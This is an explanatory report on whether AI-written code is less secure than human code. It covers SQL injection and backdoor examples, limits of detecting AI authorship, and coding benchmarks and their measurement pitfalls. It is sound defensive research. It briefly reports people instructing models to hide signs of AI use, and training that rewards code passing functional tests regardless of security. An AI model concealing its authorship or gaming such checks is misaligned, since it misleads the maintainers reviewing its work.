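# The security of AI-written code compared with human code, and the safeguards for reviewing it

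## What counts as insecure, harmful and AI-written code

In July 2026 Codeberg, a German non-profit that hosts free software projects, announced a ban on projects written mostly by generative AI, partly because they have "little safeguards to ensure that they do not include harmful code". Borisov's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* reproduces this wording from the new terms of use.

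Language models now write code ranging from the end of a line that a programmer has begun to whole applications whose owners have never read the code. The worry about this code combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that it contains more accidental flaws that an attacker could exploit than code people write themselves. The second is that it more often contains deliberate harm, such as malware or a backdoor. Counting the mistakes in a thousand model-written functions helps test the first claim but provides almost no evidence about the second, because deliberate harm requires somebody who intends it, whether a user who asks a model for malware or an outsider who tampers with the model or the material it reads.

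### One function, two kinds of danger

Take a small web application in which people keep lists of their belongings. One function looks up an item by the name the user types:

```python
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner +
             "' AND name = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function inserts the typed name directly into a database command written in the query language SQL. This works for most names, but an apostrophe, as in O'Reilly, breaks the command because the database treats it as the end of the name and reads the rest as part of the command. The flaw takes only a short change to fix, but an attacker can exploit it by typing a name that ends with text the database will run as an instruction. According to *CWE-89*, the entry for this mistake in a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE, the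 attacker may read, change or delete other people's data, or log in as someone else.

```python
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (owner, name))
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database receives the command with its structure already fixed and receives the name separately as data, so an apostrophe in the name cannot change what the command does. A coding standard for Java, SEI's *IDS00-J. Prevent SQL injection*, prescribes the same construction.

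The unrepaired function has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. Two similarly named numbering systems apply to it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers types of weakness, so CWE-89 means SQL injection in any program. A CVE identifier, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, refers to one specific vulnerability. If the belongings application became popular and someone reported the flaw, it could receive its own CVE number, with CWE-89 as its type. Until then it has none, so a count of CVEs depends on how hard people have looked for flaws as well as how many exist.

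Static analysis checks code for known bad patterns without running it. A static analysis tool would probably flag the line that inserts `name` directly into the query. That warning is a finding, which may or may not be a real vulnerability. If an earlier line had already converted the input to a number, nothing an attacker typed could do damage, but the tool might still warn. The tool might also miss a real vulnerability if the insertion happened inside an outside library. MITRE lists both kinds of error.

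Code analysers can have high error rates. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran three widely used analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half of them vulnerable and half with the vulnerability fixed. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable snapshots and 47.9% of the fixed ones. This measure is coarse, since any sufficiently serious warning in the files changed by the fix counted as a hit, and a fixed file can still contain other flaws. Even so, the number of warnings from any of the analysers distinguished vulnerable from fixed code barely better than chance. Much of the research on AI-written code counts such warnings. Using the same tool on human and AI code helps only if the tool errs about equally often on both.

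A security test runs the program and checks whether an attack on it works. Here it would log in as one user, submit a hostile name, and look for another user's items in the response. Finding any would leave little doubt that the code is insecure, but a passed test rules out only the attacks it tried.

Now suppose the programmer uses the placeholders correctly, but adds a condition above them that returns the whole table when the name equals a long string only the programmer knows. That is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour added on purpose that gives someone access or control under a condition they know. MITRE's *CWE-510* covers it under the older name "trapdoor". A tool that searches for queries built by joining strings would find nothing to flag, and the code would pass the security test too, because whoever wrote the test could not guess the string. For SQL injection, MITRE rates both manual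 review and automated analysis of source code as highly effective. For trapdoors, it rates manual review as highly effective but automated analysis as only partially effective. Both sets of ratings come from a 2014 survey, before language models could read code, so they describe older tools.

Harmful code does damage by design, while insecure code has an accidental flaw. The code alone does not always show which it is. A saboteur could write the glued version of `find_items` on purpose and, if caught, call it a mistake. MITRE suspects that malicious code can often be described as an ordinary weakness, but says nobody has investigated this closely. Official definitions don't help much in telling the two apart. MITRE's *Embedded Malicious Code* covers code that "appears to be malicious in nature", and NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *backdoor* as an undocumented way into a system,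 without mentioning intent. Some planted flaws may therefore be counted as accidents in the statistics, and nobody knows how many.

### Degrees of AI authorship

The lightest form of AI help is completion, in which the programmer types half a line and accepts or rejects the tool's suggestion for the rest. In assisted writing, the programmer asks in plain language for a function, or for edits across several files, and reads the result before adding it to the project. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Its work often arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review and then accept (merge) or reject. The heaviest form is the vibe-coded project, in which someone describes an application, accepts the generated code without reading it closely, and publishes it.

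*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides this range into six levels by what the person still has to approve. Two of the steps matter most for security. Once an agent runs commands itself, a mistake can damage the developer's machine as well as the program. Once the person approves only the finished result, a flaw can reach shared systems before anybody has checked it. The levels describe how an agent is used, so the same agent can be at a low level on one task and a high one on the next. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 for programming with little inspection of the output, but many people now use it for almost any programming by plain-language request.

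AI-written code means code whose text came mostly from a language model, whether or not a person edited it later. Even a project's own developer can find it hard to tell whether "mostly" applies. Armin Ronacher, an open-source developer, wrote in July 2026, in response to Codeberg's ban, that he could not assign authorship percentages to his own recent projects.

Outsiders have only the code and the project's history, a log of commits (saved changes), each with an author and a message. Many agents sign their commits, either through a bot account or with a line that names the tool as co-author, but users can switch the signature off or delete it. Inline suggestions leave no signature, and a squash merge, which combines several commits into one, can remove existing ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) therefore treats any count based on signatures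 as a lower bound.

A count based on one kind of trace can fall far below the true number of AI-written commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories (stored projects with their histories) for traces of Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Searching for the bot account alone found 28,154 commits, and adding signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157. GitHub Copilot had left configuration files in 92,276 projects, but a mark in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

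So far, software is not good at recognising AI-written code from the code itself. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) stripped the signatures from 7.8 million commits in 1,226 repositories and trained detectors to find the agents' work. Agents had signed about 6% of the commits in the test data. When the best detector flagged a commit, it was right about one time in three. This figure may slightly understate its accuracy, because "human" meant only that a commit had no recognised signature, and some of the false alarms could be unsigned agent work. A bigger problem is that the detectors relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the commit message. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, against 10 for a human one, so shortening the message would remove much of the evidence.

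Files that mix human and AI-written code are even harder to classify. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) tested two detectors on human-written Python files that models had partly rewritten. When classifying individual lines, the better detector had an F1 score of 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 where missed lines and false alarms lower the score.

Contributors and maintainers sometimes disagree about whether code is AI-written. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, the contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the record doesn't show who was right. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* reports that some people instruct their models to hide signs of AI use, while others are accused of using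 AI for work they did by hand.

This complicates research on public code. A study that sorts commits by signature compares declared AI code with all other code, which includes undeclared AI code. In an earlier dataset of pull requests that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 5.0% of those labelled human contained explicit agent identifiers. Such mixing tends to make the measured security gap smaller than the true one, whichever kind of code is safer. Researchers who generate the AI code themselves avoid this problem, but their tasks are more artificial.

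### From prompt to release

The item search example also shows where somebody could catch a flaw. It begins with a prompt to add a search box. Even at this stage, the developer can require placeholders in every query, either in the prompt or in a standing instruction file that the agent reads each session. When the model then generates the code, its training affects which version of `find_items` it produces, and the software around the model can restrict the commands it runs and the packages it installs.

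Next, the agent or a build server runs the program's tests and perhaps a static analyser, and any errors go back to the model, which tries again. Jha and colleagues credit this loop with letting agents work through long tasks with little human input. However, it corrects only what the checks cover. The glued query finds items correctly, so it passes if there is no security test or suitable analyser.

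At review, a person reads the pull request. In a project with several maintainers, this is usually the first time anyone other than the author of the prompt sees the change. At the merge, the project can separately refuse any change that lacks an approval or has failed a check. On release, the hosting platform can scan the project or decline to publish it, and users can verify that the files they install are the ones the project published. MITRE recommends this verification against trapdoors. It protects against tampering on the way to the user, but not against a backdoor that was in the original.

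A vibe-coded project with one owner can skip most of these steps. The owner can publish what the model generates without opening a pull request that someone else could reject. On that reading, Codeberg's complaint about safeguards is at least as much about missing steps as about the code that models produce. The clause isn't worded that way, however, since Borisov points out that it makes no exception for AI-written code that a person has since reviewed.

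### More likely per what?

Whether AI-written code is "more likely" to have vulnerabilities than human code can depend on whether they are counted per line, function, pull request or application. In an invented example, a programmer builds an application by hand with 100 functions of 12 lines each, submits it in 24 pull requests, and leaves 12 vulnerabilities in it. An agent builds an application that does the same job with 100 functions of 6 lines each, submits it in 6 pull requests, and leaves 9 vulnerabilities. The agent is faster, so its owner publishes four such applications in the time the programmer needs for one.

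| Vulnerabilities | Human-written | AI-written | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| per 100 functions | 12 | 9 | AI |
| per 1,000 lines | 10 | 15 | human |
| per pull request | 0.5 | 1.5 | human |
| per project | 12 | 9 | AI |
| in total, over the same period | 12 | 36 | human |

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) had language models rewrite 787,562 human functions from their descriptions. The models' versions were about half as long, averaging 6.56 lines against 12.76 in Python, 7.80 against 14.09 in Java and 11.36 against 26.41 in C. If both sets had the same number of findings per function, the AI code would have roughly twice as many per line. Counting per function can also mislead, because Improta and colleagues attribute much of the missing length to error handling and input checks that the models left out, so two functions with the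 same description may not do the same job.

File size causes a similar distortion. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) scanned files that set up cloud services and divided the number of findings by the number of resources (such as servers and storage areas) each file declares. Among human-written files, the rate fell from 4.51 findings per resource in files with a single resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. The human files declared about 5 resources on average, while the AI-written ones declared about 3 for simple tasks and about 50 for complex ones. A comparison that ignored these differences would mostly measure size, so Shaw compared only files of similar size. Rankings of AI tools also depend on the unit. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of public files on GitHub, found that within a given language, the tools had similar shares of files with a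 weakness but quite different numbers of lines of code per weakness.

The right unit for measuring insecure or harmful code depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between two programs that do the same job should care about vulnerabilities per program, weighted by severity. A maintainer with limited time for review cares about the number per pull request or per line read. A hosting platform has reason to watch the total, which can rise even while each project gets safer, if code becomes easier to produce and people start many more projects. Rates per line or per function mean very little for deliberate harm, since one backdoor in 100,000 lines is enough to do the damage. The useful figures for that purpose are the share of projects that contain any harmful code and the number of people who install them.

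## Why coding models leave security flaws, and how often in tests

Models often write security flaws that they can identify when asked. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, put 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules to four systems, whose average scores ranged from 86% to 97% depending on the system and the set of rules. The same systems then wrote code for 119 small tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did best, but 29% of its working solutions failed a security test. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked models to review 89 flawed programs they had written, and the models found the flaw in 70. Blain and Noiseux run a security company whose tool had found the flaws, and the models they used, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Still, both results suggest ignorance of the rules explains only a minority of these flaws.

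Sometimes a model applies the right rule in the wrong way. In one of Patir and colleagues' tasks, a model had to put a user's text into the header of a web response, where a line break is dangerous because it can start a new header. The model's code checked only that the text was valid UTF-8, a standard text encoding that allows line breaks.

### Where the flaws come from

A language model learns to write code by predicting the next piece of text in a collection of existing code. If most database queries in that collection look like the unrepaired `find_items`, a glued query is the most likely continuation. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives this as one reason for the flaws it finds, and suggests that models' especially poor results in Java may be due to the large amount of old public Java code. For the large commercial models this is conjecture, since outsiders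 cannot inspect the training data.

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing flawed code from a small model's training data reduces the flaws in the code it writes. The static analyser Semgrep found a security or quality problem in 4.98% of 4.4 million public Python functions. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the whole set and another on the set without the flagged and broken functions, then had each copy write the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's output and 2.16% of the second's. The two copies solved standard programming problems about equally well.

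Most of those warnings, however, were not about security. By the study's breakdown, security findings fell 45%, from about 5,000 to about 2,800, while findings of all kinds fell 69%. This may be partly because the cleaning covered only the last stage of training, and the model had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of other text, mostly code. Using Semgrep for both the cleaning and the grading also makes the result look better, because the second copy may only have learned to avoid code that Semgrep flags.

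Xia and Alalfi (2025) tried the same thing on a smaller scale in *Taught by the Flawed*, but they call their evidence weak because their models wrote so little usable code. The models differed clearly only on a database lookup, where the one trained on unfiltered data built the query by joining strings and the other used placeholders. A review, *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), counts ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output. These papers are decent support for the mechanism, but nobody has measured how much of a current commercial model's failure rate it explains.

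A model can also encounter insecure code in the project it is working on. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same kinds of task with secure or insecure code nearby. When the agents added a new web application beside existing ones, insecure neighbours reduced the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4% on average. The average gap was 35.4% across 20 pairs of tasks that involved completing memory-management code in real C and C++ projects. When asked to explain their choices, the agents pointed to another place in the code in 76.5% of cases, even though they recognised the vulnerability in 69.9%. Models' explanations of their own choices are weak evidence, but the measured gaps do not depend on them.

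Insecure code can satisfy the request. Someone who asks for a search box describes what it should find, and both versions of `find_items` fit that description. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested current agents with specifications that never mention security. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised the share of tasks with a working and secure result by 16 to 22 percentage points for three agents and by 1 point for a fourth. The omission therefore explains some of the failures, but even the best agent failed more than half of the tasks with the added sentence.

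Another possible cause is the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text. The model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces whatever scores well. For code, the score usually comes from functional tests. The glued query passes those tests, so nothing pushes the model towards placeholders. Veracode and Wu and colleagues both suggest this explanation, but neither has tested it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports the closest evidence, from an experiment that trained two small models with six different security rewards added to the functional one. For the larger model, 69% of programs were both working and secure with a reward based on running the code, compared with 57% with one based on a static analyser's warnings. The choice of security reward therefore matters, but a direct test of the explanation would train the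 same model with and without a security reward and compare the flaws.

Finally, some defences depend on a rule that nobody has written down. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agents had to write a nine-line structure that holds a key and its password. The neighbouring structures all let the program print their settings in logs and reports. All six agents followed that convention, so the password appeared in reports that syft's users publish. The correct version lets the program read the password but never print it.

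Wu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely secure code when the defence is a policy the code does not show. The failures are real, but this explanation is an interpretation. The field was called "password", which would have been enough of a hint for many programmers. Adding the missing rule to the specification and rerunning the task would show whether the agents lacked the information or failed to use it.

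### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba started from 150 real vulnerabilities, covering 24 types of weakness, in Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP and Go. Of these, 115 have public CVE numbers. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their companies' own code.

Each vulnerability yields three tasks of different sizes, for a total of 450 tasks. In a function task, the benchmark blanks out the functions that contained the flaw, an average of 155 lines. In a file task, it removes the affected files completely, an average of 1,782 lines. In a repository task, it empties a larger part of the project, sometimes all of it, for an average of 4,120 lines. The agent must rewrite the missing code from a specification of what that code must do. One specification, for example, describes the command a program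 must run to attach a disk, but not how the program should launch it.

When the agent stops, hidden functional tests check the features and hidden security tests attack the running program. Wu and colleagues accepted a task only if the original fix passed both sets. They also pasted the text of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program behaves, and dropped any task where this made the security tests pass. They needed this check because many tests in the public collection they started from checked the code for certain words, and an agent could have passed some of them by writing the right comment.

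Six agents attempted every task once, at their highest reasoning setting and without internet access.

| Agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions | Working and secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
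| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

On these tasks, a user who accepted Claude Fable 5's code because it worked would have received the vulnerability 72% of the time. The ranking of the top two models means little, because Claude Fable 5 solved 113 tasks securely and GPT-5.6-Sol solved 111, with one attempt at each task, and Claude Fable 5 also lost some attempts to Anthropic's own content filter. Kimi-K3's results are more informative, because it produced working code most often but secure code least often. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.8-Max, one of the models they tested, to write the tests and specifications. It came third, so any advantage was probably small.

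Of the 450 tasks, 198 were solved securely by at least one of the six agents, but only 19 by all six. The absolute scores would probably be higher on a random sample of vulnerabilities, because Wu and colleagues favoured public ones with large fixes in large projects.

Working code became rarer as tasks grew from functions to repositories, but code that was both working and secure mostly did not. GPT-5.6-Sol produced working and secure results for 20.0% of function tasks and 30.7% of repository tasks. Wu and colleagues describe the trend as flat or rising for every model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. That model produced much less working code on repository tasks, however, and the secure share of its working solutions barely changed. Wu and colleagues guess that an agent filling a gap tends to rebuild what the surrounding code suggests, including the old flaw, while an agent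 starting from scratch can design the checks itself. Vechev's results in C and C++ make that guess more plausible.

Working longer did not lead to more secure code either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns (steps in which the agent reads, writes or runs something), while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and solved fewer tasks securely. For most agents, secure solutions took about as many turns as insecure solutions to the same kind of task.

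Kimi-K3's work on a configuration importer shows how the extra effort can fail to catch security flaws. The agent wrote its own test program with 33 checks, and found and fixed a problem with corrupted files, but none of the checks tried a hostile file. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the importer used a parser setting that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the same library's safe parser and passed all the tests.

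The type of weakness affected the results much more than the choice of agent. Together, the six agents produced working and secure code in 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, 24% for injection and 18% for access control. For information exposure, as in the syft case, they succeeded in one of 144 attempts. They succeeded in three of 126 attempts for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker should not be able to reach. These last two groups contain only seven or eight vulnerabilities each, so their exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between them and the other groups is too wide to be due to sampling chance.

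Memory safety often depends on a check that a careful programmer would write anyway, such as whether a list is empty before taking its first item. In an image library, five of the six agents included that check, and the sixth agent's program crashed. By contrast, all six agents let LocalAI, an AI-model server, read any file on its disk at a user's request. The fix is a single check that the file is in the models folder, but nothing in the specification suggested it.

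Scores differ between languages mostly because their tasks test different kinds of flaw. C had the highest pooled score, 30%, and nearly all of its tasks concern memory safety. PHP had the lowest, 10%, and most of its tasks concern injection, access control and file handling.

### Veracode's results

Veracode, which sells code scanning, has tested more than 100 models on a set of 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, covering four types of weakness. In each task, the model receives a comment describing a function and completes the function, which it can do securely or insecurely. Veracode then uses its own static analyser to determine whether the result passes.

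Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives the summer 2026 results for 11 new models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 tied for second at 62%, according to Underhill's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (2026). Veracode recommends its own scanning and repair products as the remedy, which is a reason to read the press release with some care, but it also published its method and the scores of named models, which makes the numbers easier to assess.

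Models cluster just above 50% because they tend to handle two of the four task types well and two badly, and each type accounts for 20 of the 80 tasks. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives average pass rates of 83% for SQL injection and 87% for choosing a sound encryption method. The rate is 15% for cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that an attacker has inserted into it, and 12% for log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's log. Some of those failures may be false alarms, since the analyser examines only one function.

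Veracode mainly argues that security has stalled, because the average pass rate was 55% in its first report and is 56% now. But an average over a changing set of models is a poor guide to the best ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models had already scored 70% to 72% in Veracode's spring update, above the summer leader. Veracode's contrast with the models' near-perfect syntax is also weaker than it sounds, because correct syntax means that the code compiles, and code that compiles may still do the wrong thing.

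### Why the rates differ so much

Veracode's 68% and the benchmark's 25.1% aren't comparable, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 writes safer code than Claude Fable 5. Veracode passes a completion if its analyser finds no relevant flaw, even if the function doesn't work, while Wu and colleagues require code that works and also withstands an attack. Veracode tests models on their own, on single functions and four weakness types. Wu and colleagues test agents on up to thousands of lines of code and 24 weakness types. None of the models named in Veracode's results is among the six agents.

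Even the ranking of weakness types reverses between the two sets of tests. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, 24% of working solutions were secure when the risk was SQL injection, and 35% when it was cross-site scripting. In Veracode's tests, SQL injection was far easier to avoid than cross-site scripting. A short function with one query probably resembles many examples that use placeholders, while the benchmark's SQL tasks come from larger projects where a real developer had already introduced a vulnerability.

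GPT-5.5's score depends heavily on the test. It scored 68% with Veracode but at most 36% in a study that used different tasks and a stricter measure. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Ilya Kabanov ran GPT-5.5 and three other models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw being tested. Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, paid for the study and said it had not influenced the design.

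Failure rates were much lower in other tests. *SecReason* (2026) found that between 13.2% and 35.6% of working programs failed security tests on CWEval, the set of small tasks that Patir and colleagues also used. In *SPLASH* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol wrote insecure code on only 6% and 8% of 80 tasks, but when they worked as agents, 31% and 34% of their working solutions were insecure. But in Patir and colleagues' tests, letting GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini work as an agent, with access to files and a command line, raised its share of working and secure solutions on the small tasks from 60.5% to 91.6%.

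These tests provide little evidence yet about the GPT-6 generation. At the end of October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that Claude and GPT-6 led a security leaderboard, and described progress as slow.

The best-known early figure comes from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then a new completion tool. According to Blain and Noiseux's summary, the study used 89 scenarios covering 18 types of weakness, and about 40% of Copilot's suggestions contained vulnerabilities. The figure describes one old tool in situations that Pearce and colleagues picked because a security mistake was possible. It is not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure, though people still cite it that way, and it cannot be treated as the start of a trend that continues through Veracode's 44% failure rate to the benchmark's 75%.

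### The missing human score

These figures don't show whether a person would have done better. The Last Secure Code Benchmark includes code written by people, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of how often programmers get such code right at the first attempt. Every task is based on code that had a vulnerability and was later fixed, so by design the original fails the security tests and the fix passes them all. Whoever wrote the fix also knew where the flaw was.

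An invented example shows how much this selection leaves out. Suppose a set of projects has 1,000 places where a programmer could introduce a vulnerability, and human developers did so in 20. An agent writes the same code and also leaves 20 vulnerabilities, 15 of them in the same places, because some code is hard for everybody. A benchmark built from the 20 human failures doesn't test the other 980 places. The agent would score 25% on it, for avoiding 5 of the 20 failures, although its overall record is as good as the humans'. If the agent left 60 vulnerabilities, again with 15 in the places where humans failed, it would still score 25%, despite leaving three times as many as the humans.

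Models' memory of public code may also distort test results. Wu and colleagues' experts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes reproduced a project's original code along with its flaw. This is a real failure, but it may be less common when someone asks for a program that does not exist yet.

Veracode's tasks avoid this problem because they do not come from known human failures. However, each of the 80 functions offers a chance to make one of four mistakes, and much ordinary code does not, so the 44% failure rate cannot be the share of all AI-written functions that are vulnerable. Veracode also published no scores for human programmers on the same tasks, so its results do not show whether they would have failed more or less often.

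## Human and AI code written for the same task

One way to get the missing human score is to check human and AI code written for the same task in the same way. Improta and colleagues did this with their 787,562 rewritten functions, whose human originals came from more than 34,000 public GitHub projects. Three language models each wrote a version from the programmer's description and the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs. Semgrep scanned the human version and the three AI versions for security problems.

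DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code in all three languages. The third model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-20B for C.

The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding in each language. In Java, Semgrep flagged 6,660 of the 221,795 human functions (3.0%) and 18,144 of the functions by OpenAI's model (8.2%).

| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
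|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

All three models did worse than people in Java, and two did worse in Python. In C there was little difference, except that Qwen had a lower rate, partly because about 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed and Semgrep can't flag code it can't parse. When such functions are excluded from both sets, the rates are roughly 8.0% for Qwen and 9.3% for people.

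Semgrep also grades its findings by severity, giving the highest grades to patterns that are dangerous whatever the surrounding code does. In C, human code had 13,565 of these high-severity findings and the OpenAI model's code had 5,941, even though the two had similar shares of flagged functions. In Java, human code had the fewest, with 889. Qwen's code had 1,409, and the other two models' code had about 7 and 11 times the human number.

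OpenAI's better results in C may be partly due to the change of model. When Improta and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B write 1,000 Python and 1,000 Java functions, it produced fewer vulnerable ones than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the language clearly matters too, because DeepSeek-Coder was the same model throughout, and its rate of vulnerable code went from more than six times the human rate in Java to about the same in C.

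### The same findings per line

The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, so counting by line makes the models look much worse. Dividing the total findings by the total length of the code gives these rates per 1,000 lines:

| Findings per 1,000 lines | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 7.1 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 16.6 |
| Java | 3.7 | 15.0 | 45.4 | 14.0 |
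| C | 7.8 | 11.8 | 25.2 | 10.5 |
| C, high severity only | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

Per line of code, every model's code has more findings than human code in every language. The models' advantage on serious flaws in C also mostly disappears. Human C code had more than twice as many high-severity findings per function as the OpenAI model's code, but only about a quarter more per line.

Nobody verified whether the shorter versions did the same job, because that would have required tests for hundreds of thousands of functions. Somebody may have to add the missing checks later, and may make mistakes doing so. The count per function therefore probably makes the models look better than they are, while the count per line makes a model that was merely concise look worse than it is.

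### Which weaknesses grow and which shrink

In Python, the largest increase was in command injection (CWE-78), where a program passes text to the operating system in a way that lets an attacker add commands. Semgrep found 2,243 cases in the human code and 13,419 in the OpenAI model's code. Unsafe reading of XML files, which can let a malicious file pull in other files from the server, rose from 267 cases in the human code to 4,587 in the model's. SQL injection, the flaw in `find_items`, was about equally common in the human code and in each model's code, with 1,200 to 1,300 cases in each.

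The Python totals understate the difference. About half of the findings in human code were of a single type, a failure to check for unusual conditions, and Semgrep rated most of these at its lowest severity. The OpenAI model's code had 1.6 times as many findings as human code with that type included, and about three times as many without it.

In Java, the models' code wrote sensitive data to logs more often than human code did. Semgrep found 3,736 cases in human code, 6,915 in the OpenAI model's and 30,031 in DeepSeek-Coder's. These leaks and leftover debugging code made up 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's Java findings, so its 19.6% rate mostly reflects code that prints what the program is doing. How much harm that does depends on what the program prints and who can read it. Path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder, is more clearly a flaw. Semgrep found 14 cases in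 human Java code and 2,886 in the OpenAI model's.

Buffer overflows were the main weakness that was less common in AI-written C code. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for data, which can let an attacker take control of the program. Human C code had 29,164 buffer overflows, half of all its findings, compared with 22,454 in the OpenAI model's code and 14,231 in Qwen's. Some other weaknesses were more common in AI-written C code, including command injection and race conditions. In a race condition, an attacker changes something, such as a file, after the program checks it but before the program uses it. The OpenAI model's code had 5,231 race conditions, compared with 3,089 in human code.

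However, the models had fewer buffer overflows mainly because they wrote less code. Per 1,000 lines, human code had 3.9 overflows, Qwen's had 4.1 and the OpenAI model's had 5.5.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations behind. The results also depend on one scanner, which flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code in Tang and colleagues' tests. Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms cancel out because the same rules apply to every author, but they acknowledge that one author's style may trigger a rule. DeepSeek-Coder's log messages could be an example.

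Most of the human-written Python and Java functions come from a collection that favours popular projects, where other people may have reviewed and repaired the code for years. The study compares this code with a model's first draft, so it can't show whether a programmer's first draft would have been better than the model's.

The models also lacked information that the original programmers had. A programmer can see which other functions call the one being written and whether they have already checked the input, while the models had only a short description and the function's first line. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier version of the study, saying that the models arguably had a different task. It also mentions a comparison that gave people and models the same instructions, but a single programmer wrote all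 the human code in that comparison.

Context from the rest of the project might help a model, although Vechev's experiments show that insecure code nearby can also make its output worse. Some studies of public repositories, where models do have that context, find the opposite of the Python and Java results. On the other hand, some of the original functions may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models' versions more like the human ones and the measured gap too small.

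### A newer model on harder tasks

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 functions, 200 in each language. Its functions averaged 99% of the length of the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, so counting by line makes much less difference here.

Semgrep flagged 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clear in Python, at 28.0% against 15.5%, and borderline in C, at 46.5% against 40.0%. In Java, where the older models had done worst, the gap of 16.0% against 12.5% could have been chance. High-severity findings were more common in Claude's code only in Python, where they affected 7.5% of its functions and 1.5% of the human ones. Command injection was again part of the reason, with 26 findings in Claude's Python code and 8 in the human Python code.

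These rates are much higher than humans or AI would get on ordinary code, because the researchers chose the functions for their difficulty. They drew them from 27,346 tasks on which at least two of the three older models had each produced three or more security or general quality findings, with at least one type in common. Code for such tasks draws more warnings whoever writes it, which is why Semgrep flagged 15.5% of the human Python functions in this sample but only 5.6% in the full collection.

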